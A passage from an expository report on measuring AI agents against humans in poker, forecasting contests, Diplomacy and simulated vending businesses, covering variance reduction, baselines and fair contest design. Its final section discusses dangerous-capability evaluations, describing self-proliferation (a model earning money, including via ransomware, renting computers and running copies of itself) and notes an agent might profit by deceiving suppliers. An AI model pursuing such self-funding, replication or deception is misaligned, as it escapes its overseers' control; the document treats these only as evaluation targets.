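| Bad | 20% | −50 | 28 + 20 = +48 | −2 |

The corrected results still average 0.8 × 38 − 0.2 × 2 = 30, the correct value, even though the estimates were wrong. Their standard deviation is 16, compared with 40 for the raw results. With perfect estimates of +50 and −50, the corrected result would be 30 whichever card came up.

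The average stays correct because each correction averages zero over all possible cards. This holds for any estimates, as long as nobody changes them after seeing the cards, so a player can't get a better score by playing to suit the estimates.

AIVAT treats a program's random choices in the same way. If a program bluffs with a certain hand 30% of the time, the choice to bluff is a chance event with known odds. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the program could have held while making the same bets. Both steps require knowing the exact strategy of at least one player, so they work well for a match between a human and a program, but not for one between two language models whose probabilities nobody knows.

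In Burch and colleagues' simulations of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

| True edge per 100 hands | Hands needed with raw winnings | Hands needed with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530,000 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 132,000 | 13,000 |
| 20 | 33,000 | 3,200 |

AIVAT's benefit depends on how accurate its estimates are. In a tiny version of poker where the researchers had almost perfect estimates, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. When one player called or raised at random, which the estimates didn't anticipate, AIVAT removed 48% to 75%.

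### Programs against professionals

Three matches between 2015 and 2019 are the main evidence that programs can beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. The first two standard errors below are estimates based on an assumed standard deviation of 130 per 100 hands.

| Program | Hands | Program's result per 100 hands | Standard error | Result in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico (2015) | 80,000 | −9.2 | 4.6 | −2.0 |
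| Libratus (2017) | 120,000 | +14.7 | 3.8 | +3.9 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 10,000 | +4.8 | 2.5 | +1.9 |

Carnegie Mellon University's poker program Claudico lost $732,713 in play money to four professionals, with a big blind of $100. The university called this a "statistical tie" because the professionals' lead was not quite large enough to be statistically significant (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). The poker magazine Card Player reported it as a win for the professionals, under the headline *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World’s Top Bot*. Burch and colleagues describe the result as "on the edge of statistical significance", but note that professionals consider such a margin huge.

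The professionals' lead is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation was below about 132 big blinds per 100 hands. A small difference in standard deviation shouldn't decide whether the match counts as a win or a tie. With a standard deviation of 130, the 95% interval for Claudico's loss runs from about 0 to 18 big blinds per 100 hands, and the upper end is more than three times what a strong professional usually wins. The match was therefore weak evidence that Claudico was worse than the professionals, and no evidence that the two sides were equal.

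Most of the lead also came from one player. According to The Robot Report, Bjorn Li won $529,033, Doug Polk won $213,671 and Dong Kim won $70,491, while Jason Les lost $80,482. Without Li, the other three were ahead by only 3.4 big blinds per 100 hands, well within the noise. Dropping the biggest winner after seeing the results would be unfair to the humans, but four players are too few to show how professionals in general would have done.

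Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, beat four poker professionals in January 2017. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that it won by $1,766,250 over 20 days, which its developers called statistically significant. With the same $100 big blind, its lead is nearly four standard errors. Between equal players, luck would give either side a lead that large in only about one in 10,000 matches.

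*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, reported that the poker program Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands at a table with five professionals. That figure was corrected with AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck on the results. Raw winnings over 10,000 hands would have been much too noisy to reveal an edge of that size. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the match among the landmark uses of AIVAT.

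Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was better than the humans and got a p-value of 2.8%. A two-sided test would have given about 5.6%, so Pluribus's win was no stronger, measured in standard errors, than Claudico's loss. Yet people remember the win as a superhuman performance and the loss as a tie. The evidence for Pluribus also includes a second experiment, in which it beat single professionals who each faced five copies of it.

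### Language models at the poker table

Most poker contests for language models have had no human players at all.

| Contest | Models | Hands | Mirrored deals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PokerBattle (2025) | 9 | 3,799 per model | No |
| Vals AI | 17 | 20,000, with ten seats at the table | None known |
| Poker Arena (2026) | 7 | 1,000, in 50 tournaments | None known |
| Kaggle Game Arena (2026) | 10 | 180,000 per model | Yes |

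PokerBattle got the most attention. Nine models played for five days with $100,000 each and a big blind of $20, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made $33,641 and Grok made $28,796, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. Meta's Llama 4 lost all its money.

These profits are equivalent to 48, 44 and 38 big blinds per 100 hands, about eight to ten times what a strong professional wins. But if the standard deviation was around 130, each has a standard error of about 21. The gap of four big blinds between first and second place is much smaller than its standard error of about 30. The profit of o3, the best of the nine, is only 2.3 standard errors above zero. If none of the nine had any edge, at least one would do that well in about 9% of such contests.

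The models' mistakes may be more informative than their profits, because even one misread hand is clear evidence of a weakness, unlike one lost hand. The organisers recorded the reasoning behind every decision, and the poker player Victoria Livschitz later analysed it, according to Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*. TechRadar reports that the models struggled with bluffing and basic mathematics.

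The smaller contests can't support a ranking either. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* put GPT-5.2 only slightly ahead. *Poker Arena* (2026) used 1,000 hands, which would give a standard error of about 41 in a two-player game. It reports a profile of nine abilities instead of a single ranking, and lists human baselines as future work.

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind helps to run, is much more careful. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had every pair of models play 20,000 hands of poker, or 900,000 in all. They used mirrored deals and knew of no earlier language-model poker test that did. Their chess ranking needed only 40 games per pair. Even without mirroring, a standard deviation of 130 would give each model's overall poker result a standard error of only about 3.

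The models played episodes of 100 hands and could see every earlier hand in the episode, including their opponent's cards. They could learn an opponent's habits this way, but a wrong guess about those habits could also affect many hands in a row, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole episodes instead of single hands.

Google also broadcast a knockout tournament between the top eight models over three days in February 2026, with commentary from poker professionals (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Knockouts are exciting partly because one unlucky match can eliminate a player. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe such brackets as a way to communicate with the public, and base their analysis on the full set of matches.

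Even Game Arena doesn't establish which model is best at poker. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, reports overlapping 95% intervals for the top three players, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Game Arena now schedules more matches between models whose order is still unclear and fewer between those whose order is clear, which reduced the number of episodes by about 62%.

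The update also combines ten games into one leaderboard, counting each episode as a win, a draw or a loss. This stops a few very large pots from deciding the ranking, but it ignores how much a player wins or loses. A model that won 10 big blinds in 70% of its episodes and lost 100 in the rest would look strong, although it would lose 23 big blinds per episode on average.

### Against a nearly unbeatable program

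A match against a fixed, very strong opponent shows how good a model is in absolute terms. Provost and colleagues tested language models against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. GTO Wizard AI had earlier beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues work for the company that owns the program and sells poker training, so they have a commercial interest in the program's reputation.

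Each model played 5,000 hands. So did four naive strategies, which makes this one of the few poker tests with proper baselines.

| Player | Raw winnings per 100 hands | After AIVAT | Standard error after AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
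| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Always check or call | −269.3 | −241.0 | 13.4 |
| Random | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| Always bet everything | −332.4 | −380.6 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips from a superhuman program, but they were lucky. After correcting for luck, each was losing by more than four standard errors. A developer who announced only the chips won would have been telling the truth but misleading readers.

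Every language model in the test beat the random player, but that is very easy to do. Grok 4 was not significantly better than a player who folds every hand, and GPT-4 was much worse. Always folding is hard to beat here because it loses only the forced bets, which average 75 big blinds per 100 hands, while a weak player who keeps betting can lose far more.

The order at the top is uncertain too. GPT-5.3's lead over Claude Opus 4.5, in fifth place at −22.3, is only about one standard error. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly four, so the test does separate the best models from the middling ones. (Provost and colleagues' summary table gives one standard error for some players and two for others, so the figures here come from their detailed results.)

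No humans took part in the test against GTO Wizard AI, so it is hard to say how the models compare with professionals. The professionals who faced Libratus lost 14.7 per 100 hands, close to GPT-5.3's loss of 16.0. But GTO Wizard AI may be stronger or weaker than Libratus, and the 95% interval for the professionals' loss runs from about 7 to 22. The similar losses justify testing professionals and language models against the same program, but they don't yet show that the two are equally good.

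Newer models and better software have narrowed the gap. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave models detailed advice written by experienced players and used software to select the advice relevant to each decision. GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 per 100 hands. The paper's title calls this "expert-level" play, though the study had no human baseline.

A simple rule-based bot with no language model lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the model did contribute something. Both the paper's agents and the rule-based bot lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, so that comparison, which the paper stresses, provides little evidence about the language models.

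### How rank depends on the opponents

A good result against an equilibrium program doesn't mean a player would do well against everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. A player who always picks rock will break even against it on average, but will lose to anyone who notices the habit.

Provost and colleagues suspect that language models have the same weakness in poker. Before the shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never took advantage of this. A professional might, and the models would then do worse against humans than their scores suggest.

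A trivial strategy can do well against weak opponents. A player that always bets everything did even worse than random against GTO Wizard AI, but it wins every forced bet against an opponent who always folds.

| Player | Against someone who always folds | Against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet everything | +75 | −381 |
| GTO Wizard AI | +65 | 0 |

A player who always bets everything wins more from a player who always folds than the superhuman program does, because the program uses an equilibrium strategy, which protects against losses instead of exploiting mistakes. If both entered a contest in which everyone plays everyone else, and more than about 73 other entrants all folded every hand, the player who always bets everything would finish first and the program second, even though that player would lose 381 big blinds per 100 hands to the program.

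*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that even good human players often rely on exploitative strategies, which work against weaker human opponents but fail against equilibrium programs. Language models learn from what such players write.

PokerBattle may have rewarded the same kind of skill. Its top three models made a combined profit of $99,128, almost the same as the $100,000 that Llama 4 lost. They didn't necessarily win that money from Llama 4, but without such a weak player there would have been much less to win, and the final ranking might have been different.

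Many leaderboards can't represent this problem. Game Arena's combined ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player one strength and assumes:

chance that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

If A beats B two thirds of the time, and B beats C two thirds of the time, then under the model A should beat C four fifths of the time. But in rock-paper-scissors, C might beat A every time. A single number for each player summarizes results well when strong players consistently beat weak ones, but it hides any exceptions.

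### Diplomacy

Opponents matter even more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and fight over a map of Europe. The game has no dice, but players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so each player's result depends heavily on whom the neighbours decide to trust or attack. An equilibrium strategy can't guarantee that a player won't lose here, because several players can gang up on one.

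In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an anonymous online league. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so equally good players would average 14.3%.

The result is impressive, but it comes from only 40 games. A score between 0% and 100% that averages 25.8% can have a standard deviation of at most 44 points, so the standard error over 40 independent games is at most 7 points. Cicero's lead over an equal share was therefore at least 1.7 standard errors, and probably more, since players often share the points, which lowers the standard deviation. However, the games weren't fully independent, because the 82 people filled 240 seats and so many of them met Cicero more than once.

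Cicero's score also depends on who its opponents were. A program that keeps its promises might do well in a league where most players cooperate and badly in one where most of them lie. The score is good evidence of how well Cicero plays in the league where it was tested, but weaker evidence of how it would do against Diplomacy champions.

Recent tests have mostly pitted language models against other programs. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), selected models played France in 20 games each against identical opponents. This makes the comparison between models fair. But if an average player wins one game in seven (14%), the standard error of a model's win rate is about 8 percentage points, so the test could reliably distinguish a model from an average player only if the model won about 37% of its games.

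The paper's scoring system helps by having more levels than a win or a loss, but it also favours caution. A model gets a point for each year it survives and each supply centre (a key territory) it holds at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. A model that survives a 20-year game with three centres scores 23. A bolder model that ends half of its 20-year games with 12 centres, and is eliminated after ten years in the other half, averages (32 + 10) / 2 = 21. The cautious model ranks higher, though many Diplomacy players would say the bolder one plays better.

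*DipLLM* (2025) avoids the shortage of games by leaving out negotiation, so programs can play many of them quickly. Its agent controlled one country while copies of a rival program controlled the other six. It won 22.3% of its games, with an error of 0.2 percentage points, so luck can't explain its lead over the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally good. At that level of skill, a contest would need about 150 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead, nearly four times as many as Cicero played. But an agent that can exploit one copy of a program can exploit all six, whereas human opponents would have different weaknesses and could also talk to one another.

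*SPIN-Bench* (2025) has an even easier setting, meant to test basic skill, in which the neutral countries never move. An agent that marches all its armies into its neighbours' land would do well there. Against six players who fight back, the same agent would leave its own territory undefended and could be one of the first eliminated.

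## How should a contest between agents and humans be designed?

Many of the contests described so far could not have shown whether AI agents match strong humans, because some had no human players and others were too short. Before a contest starts, organisers decide which claim to test, then who will play and for how long.

### Choosing the claim and the players

The claim "AI beats human forecasters" is too vague to test. It could mean that one language model beats a typical professional, or that the best AI systems together beat a team of professionals. Metaculus compares language models by running 65 of its own bots with the same prompt and leaving them unchanged for the whole season. It compares AI with professionals by combining the forecasts of the ten best bots from any developer, and developers may improve their bots during the season. A good result for that team is evidence of what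 AI developers could achieve in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about any particular program, because the bots changed somewhat during the season.

The organiser also has to limit how much developers help their agents. The rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow no human in the loop and only one prize-eligible bot per user, which stops someone from entering 20 versions of a bot and winning with the luckiest. In 2024, Metaculus also advised developers not to test their bots on open questions. A developer who adjusts a bot until its answer looks right is in effect submitting a human forecast.

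The contest should also include simple reference players, because an agent and a human could tie while both do worse than a naive strategy. Organisers can calculate a constant forecast's score afterwards, but they should run a simple bot, or a player that copies market prices, during the contest because they may not be able to reconstruct the information it would have had.

### Pairing

Pairing means all entrants face the same questions, trading days or deals. It makes a comparison more precise because anything that affects both sides equally cancels out when we subtract one score from the other.

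Aldous shows how this works for the Brier score. A forecaster's expected score on a question is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Here p is the true probability and q is the forecast. The first part measures how unpredictable the event is and is the same for everyone who answers the question. The second part measures the forecaster's error. If two forecasters answer different questions, the gap between their scores includes any difference in difficulty. The first part cancels when they answer the same questions, and so does much of the luck, because a surprising outcome usually makes both scores worse.

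Giving both forecasters the same questions can greatly reduce the number needed. In the earlier example, it took about 660 shared questions to tell a forecaster who always said 70% from one who always said 60%. If each had a separate set of questions, the variance of the gap between their scores would be five times as large, and each would need about 3,300 questions.

A bot's rank can also depend on whether its score includes questions the humans didn't answer. In 2024, one of Metaculus's bots gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot gave it 62%. "Rockstar" won, and the bot lost 383 points on a question the professionals hadn't answered. Partly for this reason, in the interim results the bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with the professionals on shared questions.

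Entrants should also answer at the same time. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half. A professional who answered on the first day and never revised the forecast would have had older news than the bots. The time gap is much bigger in ForecastBench's comparison, because its superforecasters answered different questions in 2024.

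### Live contest or backtest?

Researchers can repeat a backtest as often as they like, but it may leak the answers, as in Wang's test of the headline rule. A live contest avoids this problem because the outcomes haven't happened yet, but it happens only once.

Repeating a contest lets researchers change one thing at a time. Liptay and colleagues stored about 10,100 web pages for each question, so that every agent could search the same material. When agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143. When the models received the same research summaries and couldn't search, Gemini led with 0.141 and Opus fell to 0.153. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from better research rather than better judgment. The organisers of a live contest could learn this only if they had entered both versions from the start.

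A backtest also goes out of date when models are trained on newer data. The questions were about events in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the forecast date.

Backtests are even harder to run fairly when humans take part, because people also remember the news from the test period, and organisers can't avoid this by choosing an earlier training cutoff, as they can with a model. A comparison with humans should therefore usually be live. Poker largely avoids this problem, because organisers can deal new hands at any time.

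### A fair human baseline

Reports on human baselines often leave out basic details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites 2025 work by Wei and colleagues on AI developers who claim that a model scores "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Forty-nine of the reports had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the humans.

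A contest should recruit the kind of people that its conclusions will be about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. They were fact checkers who had experience testing AI, and they earned £15 an hour and completed an average of 18 tasks in 53 minutes. The researchers excluded four people who failed attention checks. The results are a reasonable baseline for careful online workers who spend about three minutes on each task, but not for experts who have days to work on one.

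Participants also need a reason to try. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot study without extra pay for correct answers and another with it. Average accuracy was higher with the extra pay in 19 of 27 comparisons. If pay made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of 19 or more would be about 3%. The comparisons probably weren't independent, and the improvement was small, but effort may matter more on harder tasks. Metaculus pays its professionals so that each question gets enough attention.

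The organiser must decide which tools the humans can use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* let participants use AI as long as they didn't rely on it exclusively, so its baseline measures people with AI help. That baseline is the right one for an employer who wants to know whether an agent would do better than the current staff. Measuring what people can do alone would require a separate group without AI. Either group should compete in the same season as the agents, because people's tools and the news change.

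The way participants enter their forecasts can favour one side. Metaculus found that some developers had raised their bots' scores on numerical questions by putting all the probability on whole numbers. Bots could submit such a forecast through software, but humans had to shape theirs by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of these questions to remove the advantage.

Most of these mistakes make the agent look better, so a developer who wants an impressive result has little reason to pay the humans more or give them extra time. Someone other than the developer should run the human side of the contest.

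### When only first place pays

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on average, but a prize for the best score does not. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If Alice said 0% or 100% instead, she would win half the time.

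Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%. People respond to this incentive. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games. He modelled the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

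Even with a hundred questions, forecasters may still have an incentive to misreport their probabilities. In the earlier tournament example, an expert who always said 50% had less than a one in a million chance of beating all 100 rivals, who said 40% or 60% at random. Copying the rivals' method would raise the expert's chance of winning to about 1% but worsen the expert's expected Brier score. Anyone who used the winner's forecasts would then be relying on probabilities that were deliberately wrong.

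Trading contests have the same problem. If only first place wins a prize, a trader who finishes second gets nothing, just like one who goes bankrupt, so borrowing heavily is a sensible strategy.

One solution is to pay everyone. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) bases each forecaster's pay on the difference between their score and the average score of the others. Forecasters can't change each other's scores, so an honest forecast gives the highest expected pay.

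If there must be a single winner, the organiser can use a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues give each of n forecasters this chance of winning a question:

chance = (1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

Each forecaster's score on a question is 1 minus their Brier score. If two forecasters say 80% and 60% and the event happens, they score 0.96 and 0.84, so the first has a (1 + 0.12) / 2 = 56% chance of winning the question. The prize goes to whoever wins the most questions. Forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, as long as the questions are independent.

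The lottery adds a lot of luck, though. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning each question. Frongillo and colleagues show that going from 100 entrants to 10,000 would require roughly 200 times as many questions. They propose a different rule, under which a small change to a forecast only slightly changes the chance of winning. Forecasters then have little reason to report forecasts far from their true beliefs, and the same increase in entrants would only about double the number of questions needed.

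### How Metaculus ranks forecasters

Metaculus ranks forecasters by the sum of their peer scores, which compare each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. An average forecaster gets zero, and so does anyone who skips the question.

Ranking by the sum of scores stops a short, lucky record from winning. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked professionals and bots together over 99 questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average among the top 20, but it answered only 71 questions, and the 95% interval for that average ran from 11 to 35 points. It ranked 15th by sum. However, a good bot that joins late can also rank below a mediocre one that answers every question, so the comparison between the two teams uses the average score on shared questions.

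Each forecaster's prize is proportional to the square of their total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. In an example from Metaculus, forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 share $1,000 as $762, $190 and $48. Sylvain calculates in *New Tournament Scoring* that this rule would have given the best forecaster an average of 21% of the prize money in past tournaments, compared with 41% under the old system.

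Squaring still rewards risk a little, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its mean plus its variance. The winning bot of spring 2026 averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, with a standard deviation of about 32 per question. For that bot, the variance adds about 1% to the expected square over 288 questions, but about 10% over 30. This is why Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions, where "proper" means that honesty is the best strategy.

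Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which could otherwise tie with the professionals by copying them. Copying a good crowd works well, because the combined forecast of Metaculus's users has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Bots may still find useful forecasts elsewhere, so in 2024 Metaculus favoured questions that hadn't appeared on other sites.

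Metaculus chooses its ten-bot team using questions that the professionals don't answer. Suppose it had instead picked the best ten of 30 equally skilled bots using the 99 shared questions. If their scores were as noisy as the winning bot's, those ten would have scored about 3.5 points too high on average through luck alone. Some of that luck would have carried over into the team's score, which could have hidden the professionals' 1.25-point lead.

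### Fixing the analysis in advance

Organisers who have seen the results can usually find a scoring method that favours the side they prefer. Metaculus therefore argued in 2024 that organisers should commit to a method before collecting any data. It also planned one comparison between a bot team and a human team, so that it wouldn't have to correct for testing dozens of bots separately. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks AI developers to state what results would have disproved their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

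Small scoring choices can change a contest's rankings considerably. Metaculus proposed giving less weight to related questions. Each question in a group of N gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1), so three related questions count as 1.5 questions and 64 count as about six. In the interim results for 2024, these weights moved one bot from 13th place to sixth and another from 18th to 36th. An organiser who chose the weights after seeing the results could have favoured either bot.

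The plan also needs a stopping rule. If organisers test for a significant lead at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they find one, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a winner between two equal teams, instead of 5%.

Questions that resolve early can mislead too. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that each ask whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After one year, about two of the events have happened, and none of the other questions can resolve yet. A forecaster who said 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on those two, while one who correctly said 20% has a worse score, 0.64. After ten years, the second forecaster should be ahead, with a score of 0.16 against 0.25. A fair interim ranking would leave out every question that hasn't reached its scheduled end date, even if it has already resolved.

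### A contest that could detect a 2-point gap

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether one AI system is as accurate as a team of professionals, and decides that a gap of 2 head-to-head points (about 2% less probability on what happens) would matter. If the noise is the same as in spring 2026, the 2.8 rule requires (2.8 × 18.2 / 2)², or about 650 independent questions. Metaculus cancelled 30 of its 327 questions that season, so the organiser should prepare about 720. If the questions came in related groups of three, the organiser would need about 1,300 usable ones under Metaculus's weights.

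Ten people would struggle to answer 720 questions well, so the organiser could hire 30 professionals and randomly assign ten to each question. Each professional would answer about 15 questions a week for 16 weeks. At half an hour per question, the group would work 3,600 hours, which would cost $180,000 at $50 an hour. Each professional would also get a bonus based on the gap between their score and the others' average, with no special prize for first place.

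The developer would choose the agent using old questions, then freeze its model, prompt and software before the first new question opens. The agent would answer each question five times, with a different recorded seed each time, and submit the median. The agent's and the professionals' answers would lock at the same moment, and neither side would see the other's. The organiser would also run several reference players.

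| Reference player | What it would help to check |
|---|---|
| Always says 30% on yes-or-no questions, roughly Metaculus's long-run share of yes answers | Whether either side beats the base rate |
| Copies the market price, where there is one | Whether either side adds to public information |
| A simple bot with last season's model and prompt | Whether the agent's newer model and software help |
| The agent's own forecasts, shuffled among similar questions | Whether the agent knows which events are more likely |
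| A second copy of the agent under another name | Whether the scoring finds a gap where there is none |

The contest would end when every question had reached its scheduled end date, whoever was ahead. After 200 questions, a statistician would check the standard deviation without telling anyone the score. If the standard deviation were much higher than 18.2, the organiser could add questions. But if it were as high as in mid-2025, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 3,460 questions, so looking for a larger gap would be more realistic.

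With 650 usable questions, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. The organiser could therefore announce in advance that a measured gap of more than 1.4 points will count as a significant lead, a gap of less than 0.8 points as equivalence within 2 points, and anything in between as inconclusive.

| True gap | Chance of a significant lead | Chance of finding equivalence | Chance of an inconclusive result |
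|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| 1 point | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| 2 points | 80% | 5% | 15% |

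## When do such results count as evidence of a dangerous capability?

A profitable trade or an accurate forecast may be a sign of a dangerous capability, even though it isn't dangerous in itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, three of which are close to trading, forecasting and strategy games.

| Capability | What the model could do | Results that people might cite |
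|---|---|---|
| Self-proliferation | Earn money by itself, rent computers and run many other AI systems | Trading profits, simulated businesses |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many steps in unfamiliar settings, without much trial and error | Simulated businesses, strategy games |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence | Forecasting contests, Diplomacy |

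Forecasting has the most direct link to a dangerous capability, because Shevlane and colleagues give high scores in forecasting competitions on global affairs as an example of political strategy. Their examples of how a model might earn money are crowdwork (small paid tasks online) and ransomware attacks, but not trading. A trading agent's returns therefore count as evidence only if trading is a realistic way for a model to fund itself.

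RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests for self-proliferation more directly. It breaks autonomous replication into smaller abilities, including obtaining money and computing power, and has separate tasks for each.

### Vending-Bench and its baselines

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine. It is meant mainly to test whether models stay coherent over long tasks, but also to test their ability to acquire capital, which the paper calls "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios".

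The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, stocks the machine and sets prices. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes unsold products at their wholesale price.

Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. A human finished with $844. These models are long out of date, but the results still show how much the choice of baseline matters.

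The human baseline is one person who played once, for five hours, with no experience of the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was $1,374 higher, but two of its five runs made no profit. Even if the other three had all ended with the same amount, the standard error of the model's average would be about $700. The lead is therefore less than two standard errors, and with five runs it would need to be about 2.8 to be significant. Luck in the human's only run adds further uncertainty.

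o3-mini beat the human by playing for longer. Its runs lasted roughly 107 simulated days on average, while the human got through 67 days in the five hours. The human made about $5.10 a day and o3-mini about $3.80.

Backlund and Petersson report no trivial baseline, but we can work one out. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. An agent that spent all its messages on five-minute actions and sold nothing would get through about a week, pay $14 in fees and finish with $486. Four of the nine models averaged less than that, including GPT-4o, with $335.

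The second version of the test removes the reward for stalling, because every run lasts a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it also adds difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI notes that even top models made only a small fraction of that.

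The $63,000 figure was calculated from about $206 a day for 302 days, not taken from a person's score. One version of the benchmark therefore has a single beginner as its human baseline and the other has an estimate of what an excellent player could do, so neither shows how an ordinary shopkeeper would perform.

The final balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines at several sites, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A safety evaluator would want to know whether a profit came from sensible pricing, deceiving suppliers or a flaw in the simulation, because each would be a different kind of warning.

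### What the EU and AI companies require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

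The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. It lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities that could be a source of large-scale risk. Evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary gives "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power" as examples of how developers could demonstrate part of this, but the Code sets no minimum sample size or level of power.

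The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to report how scores compare with "human baselines (where applicable)". Its appendix on evaluations and its glossary don't mention random or do-nothing baselines. The glossary's definition of rigour excludes methodological shortcomings, and an evaluator could argue that omitting these baselines from an evaluation is one. But a developer could also follow the Code's wording and report a score that an idle agent would match.

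The Code lets developers skip some of the work if their model is similar to one that has already passed a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". On a noisy benchmark, a more capable model could easily get the same score as the older one by bad luck. Developers should have to show that the new model is not better by more than a small margin, as in an equivalence test. The Code does call for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors.

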